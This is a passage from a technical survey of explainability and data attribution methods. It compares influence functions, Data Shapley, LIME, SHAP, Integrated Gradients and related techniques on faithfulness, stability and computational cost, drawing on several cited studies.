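Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test on GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that their filter matched to the pattern. They used only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences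 with the highest influence scores contained the pattern.

In the largest model, the share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts such as which country a city is in. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar, TrackStar was best for facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. EK-FAC's extra correction did not clearly improve on K-FAC, although it did in Hong and colleagues' small networks. Word matching with BM25 found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammatical patterns.

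These scores also relied on an incorrect version of the test sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", and users rarely have one. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well for reflexives or for words like "anymore", which normally need a negative.

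Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but may help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the training text) that EK-FAC ranked as most influential among those without the pattern, then retrained. They did the same with random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

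This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify large groups of sentences that matter, but much weaker evidence about any single sentence, because the 60,000 were removed together. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

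### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out influence can miss the effect of duplicates even when it is calculated exactly. If a model can learn a fact from either of two documents, removing one changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, avoids this by applying Shapley values to training examples instead of features. It adds the examples in every possible order, retrains the model after each addition and averages each example's contribution. The model learns the fact from whichever document comes first, so each gets half the credit.

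If the value of a set is its average, or 0 when the set is empty, the Shapley values of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are about −0.83, −0.22, 0.39 and 4.67, which add up to the full average of 4. Removing the 10 lowers the average by only 2, but its Shapley value is 4.67 because it is averaged over every order of adding the numbers, including those in which the 10 comes first and raises the average from 0 to 10. Data Shapley is therefore better suited to dividing credit or payment among the people who supplied the data, while influence functions are better suited to estimating the effect of deleting one record.

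Data Shapley usually measures an example's contribution to a model's overall performance, not to a single prediction. An exact calculation also requires a model for every subset of the data, which is 16 models for four examples and more than a million for 20. Researchers instead sample some of the orders in which examples can be added, but they still need many training runs. Li and colleagues point out that the amount of computation is very different for influence functions, which use a single trained model.

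### Kernel models

For some models, the link to the training examples is part of the prediction formula. Kernel methods, such as Gaussian process regression and support vector machines, predict with a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σi αi k(x, xi)

Here k measures how similar the new input is to example i, and training sets the weights αi. *Kernel Methods and Their Derivatives* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) gives the first and second derivatives of this sum for the common choices of k. The slope for feature j is Σi αi × ∂k(x, xi)/∂xj. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to that feature, and each term is one training example's contribution. Removing an example would have a different effect from subtracting its term in the sum, because refitting the model would also change the other examples' weights.

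## Which methods are more accurate and more stable?

No method is best on every test. In recent tests, mostly on hospital data, Integrated Gradients has generally been more accurate than LIME or SHAP, while the ranking for stability depends on what the researchers vary. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large model's prediction, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and each test favors some methods over others.

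### Removing features

The most common check is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. This fall is called the explanation's comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency is how far the prediction falls when only those features are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose an explanation of the refused applicant's score includes only the debts. Resetting the debts to 0 lowers the score from 9 to 2, so the comprehensiveness is 7. Keeping the debts and resetting the missed payments lowers it from 9 to 3, so the sufficiency is 6. This sufficiency looks poor because no single feature is sufficient when features interact. Including only the missed payments would be worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 6 and a sufficiency of 7.

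Features that duplicate each other cause the opposite problem. The earlier network outputs x1 + x2, capped at 1. At (1, 1), an explanation that names only x1 has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, as if x1 did not matter.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed features, so a check can favour a method that removes them in the same way. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and takes the change in the output as the attribution. The paper's first check also perturbs features, then measures how well the attributions match the resulting changes in the prediction, with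 1 as a perfect score.

Feature ablation did best, as expected, because it nearly repeats the check. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by how well they predicted. On cases that all the models got right, the group averages were 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. In a second check, they removed features cumulatively, starting with the highest ranked, and the differences almost disappeared. In the largest group, the scores (lower is better) were 0.488 for feature ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for KernelSHAP. The first check is therefore weak evidence that feature ablation is more faithful. The study also found that explanations of more accurate models were not reliably better.

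Some checks add a little random noise to the top features instead of removing them. This favours methods that report slopes, because a slope measures how much the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly.

### Removing and retraining

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If parts of a photograph are replaced with grey holes, a classifier's prediction may fall because of the holes themselves and not because the missing pixels mattered. Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem. It removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples with holes, the test inputs resemble its training data. Janizek and colleagues used a similar procedure when they destroyed interactions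 one by one.

However, the check no longer tests the original model. In the earlier example, the model uses only the debts, and debts and missed payments always occur together. An explanation that credits only the debts is correct, but after the check deletes the debts and retrains, the new model uses the missed payments and predicts just as well, so the explanation appears to have picked a useless feature. Remove-and-retrain favours explanations that find information nothing else in the data can replace. This is more useful to a biologist choosing which genes to measure than to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

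### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also invent the data, so that they know which features determine the outcome. But a model trained on the data may not rely on those features. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the outcome depends only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could predict well from C and D, and an explanation that correctly named them would then be marked wrong for not naming A and B.

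To fix this, they generate data in well-separated clusters with independent features, so that no feature can stand in for another. Each cluster has its own list of features that matter and its own weights. They prove that the most accurate possible model must rely on the intended features, but a trained model may not be that accurate. Their neural network classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Their logistic regression, which has only one set of weights for all the clusters, classified 82% correctly.

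Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate explanations either. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) tested a type of network that explains each prediction by producing a weight for every feature. If the true function is x1 + 3x2, the correct prediction at (2, 4) is 14. The network can reach 14 with the true weights of 1 and 3, but also with weights of 7 and 0.

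Something similar happened in an experiment with a known function, where the network's mean squared error was 0.0115, close to the 0.0100 of the true function. At one point, the true slopes for the two features were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network gave −0.005 and 0.009. Adding a training penalty for weights that failed to predict the output at nearby points changed these to 0.656 and 0.913, with almost the same error. The same test could be applied to post-hoc methods, although the method tested here is not one. It would favour methods that estimate slopes, because it compares results with the true slopes.

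### OpenXAI and the coefficients of a linear model

OpenXAI was an early attempt to put such tests into one public benchmark. It covered six methods, seven real datasets and one artificial one, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. One of the datasets, HELOC, contains the credit records of 9,871 homeowners who applied for a loan secured on their home, and the models predict whether they will repay within two years. These are the results for the logistic regression:

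| Method | Pairwise rank agreement | Prediction gap | Instability (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | −0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 12.27 |
| LIME | 0.923 | 0.076 | 12.82 |
| SHAP | 0.603 | 0.045 | 12.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.599 | 0.046 | 3.64 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.039 | 14.10 |

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that an explanation puts in the correct order. SHAP seems to do little better than chance, but the "correct" order here is the order of the model's coefficients. Plain gradients were bound to score 1.000, because the gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients and the gradient of the probability is that list multiplied by a positive number.

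SHAP and gradient × input scored low because they multiply each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and a baseline. Their low scores don't mean that they misreport the model. Integrated Gradients normally does this multiplication too, and it scored 1.000 only because Agarwal and colleagues turned the multiplication off. They also set LIME to draw its copies close to the applicant and not to sort values into quartiles, which made it more like a gradient.

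Ranking a logistic regression's features by their coefficients is also almost unbeatable on the prediction gap, even though this measure seems more independent because it uses only the model's outputs. The prediction gap is the average change in the predicted probability when a little noise is added to the top-ranked features, and a larger gap is better. The coefficient ranking does well because noise of a given size changes the prediction most when it is added to the features with the largest coefficients.

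Neural networks have no such built-in answer. Their results on HELOC were much the same, with prediction gaps of 0.081 for both plain gradients and LIME and 0.044 for SHAP. On data about German loan applicants, however, SHAP had the larger gap, at 0.063 compared with 0.056 for both plain gradients and LIME. The measure still uses small amounts of noise, so it is better suited to explanations that estimate slopes than to those that divide a prediction into shares.

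Agarwal and colleagues also compared the quality of explanations for men and women by adding noise to the features that each explanation ranked as unimportant. If an explanation is faithful, this noise should barely change the prediction. The differences between the groups were most noticeable for gradient × input and SHAP on census data about incomes. Such differences matter to lenders because a method that works well on average may give one group less accurate reasons. But part of a gap may arise because the model is less certain about one group, since a probability near 50% moves more easily than one near 0% or 100%.

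### A test on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They trained three neural networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The first, StageNet, processes a patient's history in sequence. The second is a transformer, which uses attention, a mechanism that sets how strongly the network weighs each part of the input. The third is StageNet with attention added.

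This gave nine pairs of model and task. For each, Fan and colleagues explained about 1,000 predictions and scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

with both falls measured in the predicted probability. The table shows how often each method in the first column beat a random ranking, LIME and SHAP:

| Method | Beat random | Beat LIME | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
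| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |

The Chefer method combines attention weights with their gradients, so it works only on the two networks with attention. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of six pairs. GIM is a gradient method that corrects for the way attention can hide a feature's influence.

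LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random rankings in three of nine pairs. DeepLIFT did so only on networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest this happened because attention can shift to other parts of the input when one part changes, while DeepLIFT traces the change layer by layer. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

Using gradients therefore does not guarantee accuracy. SHAP, which needs no gradients, beat DeepLIFT in six of nine pairs. Integrated Gradients beat both, and this is better evidence than its OpenXAI score because the scoring here did not make the gradient correct by definition. The scoring does remove features, which suits methods that compare an input with a baseline, but SHAP is also one of those methods.

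Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 altered copies per prediction, far fewer than its software's default for tables, and more copies might have improved its results. The nine pairs also share one database, so they are not independent trials, and counting wins doesn't show how large the wins were. The transformer predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 58–59% for the other two models. This was the one case where the Chefer method did not do well.

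### Noise from rerunning a method

Tests of stability need to separate rerun noise from sensitivity to small changes in the input. Rerun noise, the variation between repeated runs of a method on the same input, is always unwelcome, but sensitivity to input changes may accurately reflect the model.

Plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline give the same result on every run because they involve no random draws. Results from LIME, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP usually vary somewhat between runs. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies of the case each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features made the top five in every run, and their order varied.

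In the experiment on income predictions, Patel ran KernelSHAP and LIME several times on the same 120 people, changing only the random seed. The variation in the explanations between runs gave a noise floor, which Patel used as a baseline for comparison. The share of the attribution that went to age typically moved by 0.44 percentage points between runs for LIME and 0.09 for KernelSHAP. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

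Patel then replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the model. With three bands of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 was treated as 29. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across all six versions of the experiment. LIME's changed by more than its noise floor in only two. In the other four, comparing a single run before the change with a single run after it could not have distinguished the effect from noise.

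LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than KernelSHAP, but it used only 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, while KernelSHAP used about 60,000. The result therefore doesn't show that LIME is inherently noisier. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so twelve times as many altered inputs would cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, which would close most of the gap.

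In the experiment, grouping ages into bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. But for 45% to 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed more than it would in almost any rerun. A lender who listed only the top three reasons would usually give the same ones, but one who told applicants how much their age counted would give many of them a different number.

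### How reliable is the ranking?

A noisy method can still rank features reliably if their scores are far enough apart. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this by running a method many times and comparing the score distributions of each pair of features. The distance between two features is 0 if their scores have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if all of its top k features are at least 0.9 apart, and the method is rated by the largest such k.

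If the scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, the distance is

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For the refused applicant, SHAP gives the debts 5 points and the missed payments 4, so Δ is 1. The distance reaches 0.9 only if σ is below about 0.37 points. With more noise than that, the lender should not tell the applicant that the debts were the main reason.

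Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases from each of four datasets, with the same number of samples for both methods. For a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the reverse was true in 0% to 36%. On two datasets, SHAP gave practically the same values every time. This can happen when there are few features, since eight features have only 256 on/off combinations and KernelSHAP can try them all. SHAP's advantage may therefore be smaller on data with many features.

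### Small changes to the input

Tests that alter the input have produced almost the opposite ranking. Pereira and colleagues slightly altered each input 20 times and measured how much the explanation changed. LIME's explanations changed much less than KernelSHAP's. In one group of accurate models, for example, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP.

The settings may explain much of this. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. With so few samples, KernelSHAP's values are likely to be noisy whether or not the input changes. LIME's kernel was very narrow, which can pull every explanation towards zero, as Tan and colleagues found for images. Explanations that are all close to zero can't differ much. LIME's low faithfulness in Pereira and colleagues' study is consistent with this.

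Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, included DeepLIFT in a similar test. They moved each input slightly towards a typical real case, kept only the altered inputs with the same predicted class, and calculated the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the new ones. All three methods explained the same neural network:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
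|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 18% | 14% | 85% |
| Bank marketing | 33% | 10% | 79% |
| HELOC | 23% | 9% | 84% |
| Cancer | 56% | 17% | 98% |
| White wine | 54% | 36% | 93% |

A correlation of 9% means that SHAP's feature rankings for nearby applicants were almost unrelated. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.997 that Patel found between repeated runs, unless SHAP used far fewer samples here. Vascotto and colleagues do not state how many samples they used, and they did not rerun LIME and SHAP on unchanged inputs, which would have shown how much of the difference was due to sampling. The results are good evidence that DeepLIFT was stable on these networks, but they don't show that the true Shapley values were unstable.

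The instability scores from OpenXAI have the same problem. They measure the largest relative change in an explanation per relative change in the model's output, on a logarithmic scale. The altered inputs differed from the original by noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001. Dividing by such a small change greatly magnifies even slight random variation between runs. SmoothGrad's result suggests that this happened. Averaging slopes over many points should make them steadier, yet SmoothGrad scored 12.27 on HELOC, compared with 1.89 for the plain gradient, probably because it used different random draws for the two inputs. Averaged over all the datasets, Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for logistic regressions, but much of its lead over LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad probably comes from using no random draws.

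### Making LIME more stable

The obvious remedy for rerun noise is to use more copies, but users rarely know how many they need. S-LIME decides this while it runs. LIME's feature selection adds one feature at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the linear fit has not yet explained. Small differences in correlation can therefore decide which feature gets in. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME checks whether the leader would probably still be ahead of the runner-up with a fresh set of copies:

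c1 − c2 > Z × √(2s²/n)

Here c1 and c2 are the two features' correlations, n is the number of copies, and s² measures how much the difference between the features varies from copy to copy. Z is 1.645 if the user accepts a 5% risk of a reversal. The 2 appears because both the current set of copies and the new one contain noise.

If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies would make it convincing and starts again. For example, if 1,000 copies give a lead that would pass only with Z = 0.5, it needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.5)² ≈ 10,800. Zhou and colleagues also limit the number of copies, because the method would otherwise run for ever when two features have exactly the same effect, since adding copies can't show which comes first. Reporting a tie would be more honest in such cases.

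GLIME, by contrast, draws mostly nearby copies and weights them equally, so it avoids spending computation on distant copies that LIME would almost ignore. Tan and colleagues tested both methods on 100 photographs, comparing the 20 most important patches across ten random seeds. With more than 2,000 copies and a kernel width of 0.25, two LIME runs shared only about 11 of their 20 patches. Two versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 copies.

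The result for GLIME-Binomial deserves caution. This version is designed to reach the same answer as LIME, so it hides each patch with a probability that depends on the kernel width. According to the formula in the paper, this probability is about one in nine million at a width of 0.25. Among 400 copies of an image with 40 patches, almost certainly none would have a patch hidden. Every copy would then be identical to the original, so the explanation would be the same every time but contain no information about which patches mattered.

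The problem disappears with a wider kernel. At a width of 1, GLIME-Binomial hides about 27% of the patches and still needs fewer copies than LIME. The other version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the input, much as SmoothGrad does, so it always has some variation to learn from. However, it explains the effect of small changes rather than of hiding patches, so switching to it for stability also changes what is being explained.

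Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. When the classifier was right, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. When it was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. The raters preferred GLIME's explanations, but their ratings don't measure faithfulness, because people can't see what the classifier computed.

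### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

More samples reduce noise, but they don't correct a method that measures the wrong thing. With enough copies, LIME gives the refused applicant the same slopes on every run, but those slopes still depend on the kernel width, and the lender can't use their stability to decide which width is right. Fixing the random seed is even less informative, because it makes the software repeat the same random draws and the same errors.

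Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get the highest possible score on their stability measure if it gives the features different scores and never changes them. Low stability also doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, because two features may really be almost equally important.

DeepLIFT was by far the most stable method in the tests by Vascotto and colleagues, with correlations of 79% to 98%, but on the hospital records it was less faithful than a random ranking in three of nine pairs. The networks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. A hospital that chose DeepLIFT for its stability on ordinary tabular data could still get explanations that were consistently wrong.

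## What does each method cost to compute?

Gradient methods usually take the least computation for neural networks with many inputs, but SHAP can also be fast for tree ensembles and for models with few features. Running times depend on the model, the settings and the hardware, so it helps to first count how many times each method runs the model.

### Passes through the network

A forward pass takes an input through the network to the output, and a backward pass then gives the slopes for all features at once. As a rule of thumb, the two passes together take about three times as long as a forward pass alone, however many features there are. Measuring the slopes by changing one feature at a time would take 150,529 forward passes for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, one for each of its 150,528 input values and one for the original photograph.

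SmoothGrad runs a forward and a backward pass for every noisy copy of the input, and Integrated Gradients does the same for every point on the line from the baseline to the input. With 50 points, Integrated Gradients takes about as long as 150 forward passes. Users can tell whether they need more points by checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the total to be right even when the individual values are far off.

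Second derivatives take longer to compute than gradients. A Hessian-vector product takes about as long as a few gradients. Multiplying the input Hessian by a vector with 1 for debt and 0 for every other feature gives the Hessian's row for debt. With d features, the full Hessian has d² entries and takes d of these products.

Integrated Hessians also has to add up second derivatives along two lines. Sarpong and Commey put its cost at K² passes for K points on each line, but this gives only one row. A table for 12 features with 50 points takes 12 × 2,500 = 30,000 Hessian-vector products. Most of this work is avoidable, because the positions s and t on the two lines matter only through their product u = st. The double integral therefore equals a single one:

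∫₀¹ (−u ln u) × ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + u(x − x′)) du

For the first lender's function, this gives 4 × ¼ = 1, as before. With 50 points, the table for 12 features would take 600 products instead of 30,000.

SmoothHess avoids these products, because it needs only ordinary gradients.

### Altered inputs

LIME runs the model once for each altered copy of the input, and for a row of a table the default is 5,000 copies. KernelSHAP uses coalitions, which are sets of features kept at the applicant's values, and runs the model once for each pairing of a coalition with a background row. Patel's 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows therefore required 60,000 runs.

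Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every coalition of features. There are 4 coalitions for the lender's two features, 1,048,576 for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. The number of model evaluations is the number of coalitions multiplied by the number of background rows.

TreeSHAP avoids this growth by working directly through the trees. Its running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth of each tree. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4 takes about 25,600 simple steps, whether the data have 10 features or 100.

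| Method | Work for one prediction | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT | 1 forward and backward pass | 1 | The network's internals |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and backward pass per noisy copy | 50 | The network's internals |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and backward pass per point | 50 | The network's internals |
| Input Hessian | d Hessian-vector products | 12 for 12 features | The internals of a smooth network |
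| Integrated Hessians, two lines | d × K² Hessian-vector products | 30,000 for 12 features | The internals of a smooth network |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per copy | 5,000 | Outputs, and training data for tables |
| KernelSHAP | Coalitions × background rows | 60,000 | Outputs and background data |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d × background rows | 1,048,576 for 20 features and one row | Outputs and background data |
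| TreeSHAP | T × L × D² simple steps | 25,600 | The trees |

KernelSHAP uses the result for each coalition to help estimate every feature's value, so the number of features doesn't directly multiply the number of runs. More features do usually require more coalitions. Sarpong and Commey instead list the computation required as samples times features.

### Measured times

In their study of hospital records, Fan and colleagues timed about 1,000 explanations and estimated how long it would take to explain the predicted risk of death for all 137,778 patients. SHAP would take 300 hours (about 7.8 seconds per patient) and LIME 64 hours (about 1.7 seconds per patient). Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME. The Chefer method, which works only on networks with attention, was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, so it would take roughly three hours.

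Fan and colleagues used 50 points for Integrated Gradients, equivalent to about 150 forward passes, and 200 copies for LIME, so the gap between the two methods' running times is about what we would expect. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, its 64 hours would become about 1,600. The 36% figure therefore understates the advantage of Integrated Gradients over LIME as most people run it.

LIME and SHAP are feasible for a doctor who wants to understand one prediction and can wait eight seconds, so Fan and colleagues go too far when they call the methods computationally infeasible for this kind of data. The description is fairer for a hospital that wants to explain every prediction and do so again after each retraining, although it could split the work between several machines. The study doesn't name its hardware, so the ratios between running times are more useful than the hours.

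Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took about 2.5 seconds each, even though Patel had chosen a random forest that predicts quickly. Patel needed 27 explanations per person, which would have taken about 305 hours for all 16,281 people in the test data, so Patel explained the predictions for 120 people instead.

Mehrotra and colleagues timed methods for images, including several that look for interactions. These are the average seconds per ImageNet photograph for three of their four networks:

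| Method | VGG | ResNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFO | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CASO | 2.44 | 2.23 | 15.97 |
| Archipelago | 9.44 | 12.18 | 7.57 |
| MoXI | 20.51 | 16.35 | 9.96 |
| H-Sets | 23.58 | 16.07 | 46.46 |

For 1,000 photographs with VGG, Integrated Gradients would take about two minutes and H-Sets six and a half hours. CASO took about 60 times as long as CAFO on the same network, although the two were equally faithful in these tests. But methods that use second derivatives aren't always slower than their rivals. On ResNet, H-Sets was slightly faster than MoXI, which relies on Shapley values, though it was far slower on MobileNet. Small differences in these timings deserve little weight, because two pairs of MoXI's results are identical down to their standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

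Janizek and colleagues timed how long each method took to calculate every pairwise interaction for 1,000 inputs to a small network trained on tabular data. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better as the number grew. With 500 features, they estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index would take 1,000 hours using only 200 samples, so they didn't finish the run.

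This version samples each pair of features separately, and 500 features form 124,750 pairs. With four model runs per sample, that makes about 100 million runs per input. The figure applies only to this simple 2020 estimator of Shapley interactions. SPEX, for instance, needs far fewer runs because each run helps to estimate many interactions.

### When the order reverses

Gradients have no advantage on tree ensembles, because the slopes are zero almost everywhere. TreeSHAP is usually fast on these models, but its running time rises quickly with the size of the trees. It takes about 80 million steps for an ensemble of 200 trees, each with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 20, compared with 25,600 for a smaller ensemble.

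With few features, computing exact Shapley values can take fewer model runs than sampling methods. For a model with 12 features, an exact calculation against a single baseline takes 4,096 runs, one for each coalition, while LIME uses 5,000 copies by default. With five features it takes 32, fewer than the 50 points of Integrated Gradients. Patel's model had 12 features, so an exact calculation with the same 40 background rows would have taken 163,840 runs, 2.7 times the 60,000 that KernelSHAP used. At the same speed, each explanation would have taken about seven seconds instead of 2.5, but repeating the calculation would have given the same result.

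For images, memory can limit the calculation of a Hessian before time does. The full Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 22.7 billion entries and takes up about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. At a hundredth of a second per row, calculating it would take 25 minutes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 input values, so its Hessian fits into 38 megabytes. H-Sets avoids storing the full Hessian by calculating one row at a time.

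### How hard are exact SHAP values?

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, but some models have shortcuts that avoid evaluating them all. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, calculating SHAP values is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average prediction. SHAP values give the average because of completeness: subtracting them all from the prediction leaves the average. The paper also shows how to recover the SHAP values from averages calculated under several different feature probabilities.

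The average is easy to calculate for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the combinations of true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. No known method solves such problems quickly in every large case.

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for logistic regression because the model uses a curve to turn log-odds into probabilities. The log-odds themselves come from a linear model, so a lender who explains those instead can calculate exact values almost instantly.

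The time needed to compute Shapley values also depends on how an absent feature is defined. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that marginal and single-baseline values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up scores, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the data distribution comes from an actual dataset. This is another reason to prefer the marginal definition for everyday use.

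Marzouk and colleagues also find that tree ensembles become hard to explain when each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. TreeSHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the results, but this doesn't work for a majority vote because the vote isn't a sum. The ensemble's score is therefore easier to explain than the final decision to approve or refuse.

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks under all three definitions. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies an exception for binarized networks, whose internal values can take only two levels. The calculation becomes tractable if the network's width and sparsity are fixed, but limiting the number of layers isn't enough. These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case. It is still possible to run all 4,096 coalitions for a network with 12 features, and good estimates may still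 be possible for larger ones.

### Faster estimates

Model runs usually take most of the time, so researchers try to get more accuracy from each one. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) propose a variant of KernelSHAP called Leverage SHAP, which picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size.

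For a model with d features, a number of coalitions roughly proportional to d log d is provably enough to bring the regression's error close to the lowest possible. KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when this was proved, though later research has reportedly provided one.

Tests of Leverage SHAP used tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP supplied the correct Shapley values. On census income data, with ten coalitions per feature, the typical error was about 20% of the overall size of the Shapley values for basic KernelSHAP, 7% for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 3% for Leverage SHAP. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the squared error of the optimised version. Doubling the number of model runs usually gives about the same reduction.

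Much of the gap between basic and optimised KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which follows every coalition with its complement, the set of features it left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They split the value function v into an odd part, which changes sign when every feature switches between on and off, and an even part, which stays the same:

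odd part = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

even part = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For the lender's function, the split is:

| Features on | Score | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| Debts only | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Missed payments only | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The odd part is exactly −4.5 + 5z1 + 4z2, so its slopes are the Shapley values, 5 and 4. The interaction that no straight-line formula could fit is entirely in the even part, which paired sampling cancels out. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves more generally that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that includes every pair of features, without having to fit the pairs. With 100 features, the regression with pairs has 5,050 terms and takes about 2,550 times as long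 to solve as the one without them.

Comparisons between estimators should count model runs rather than samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that PermutationSHAP, which adds features in a random order and then in reverse, is more accurate per sample than paired KernelSHAP. But with 10 features, each PermutationSHAP sample takes 20 model runs and a KernelSHAP pair takes two, so KernelSHAP is the better choice when the model is slow to run.

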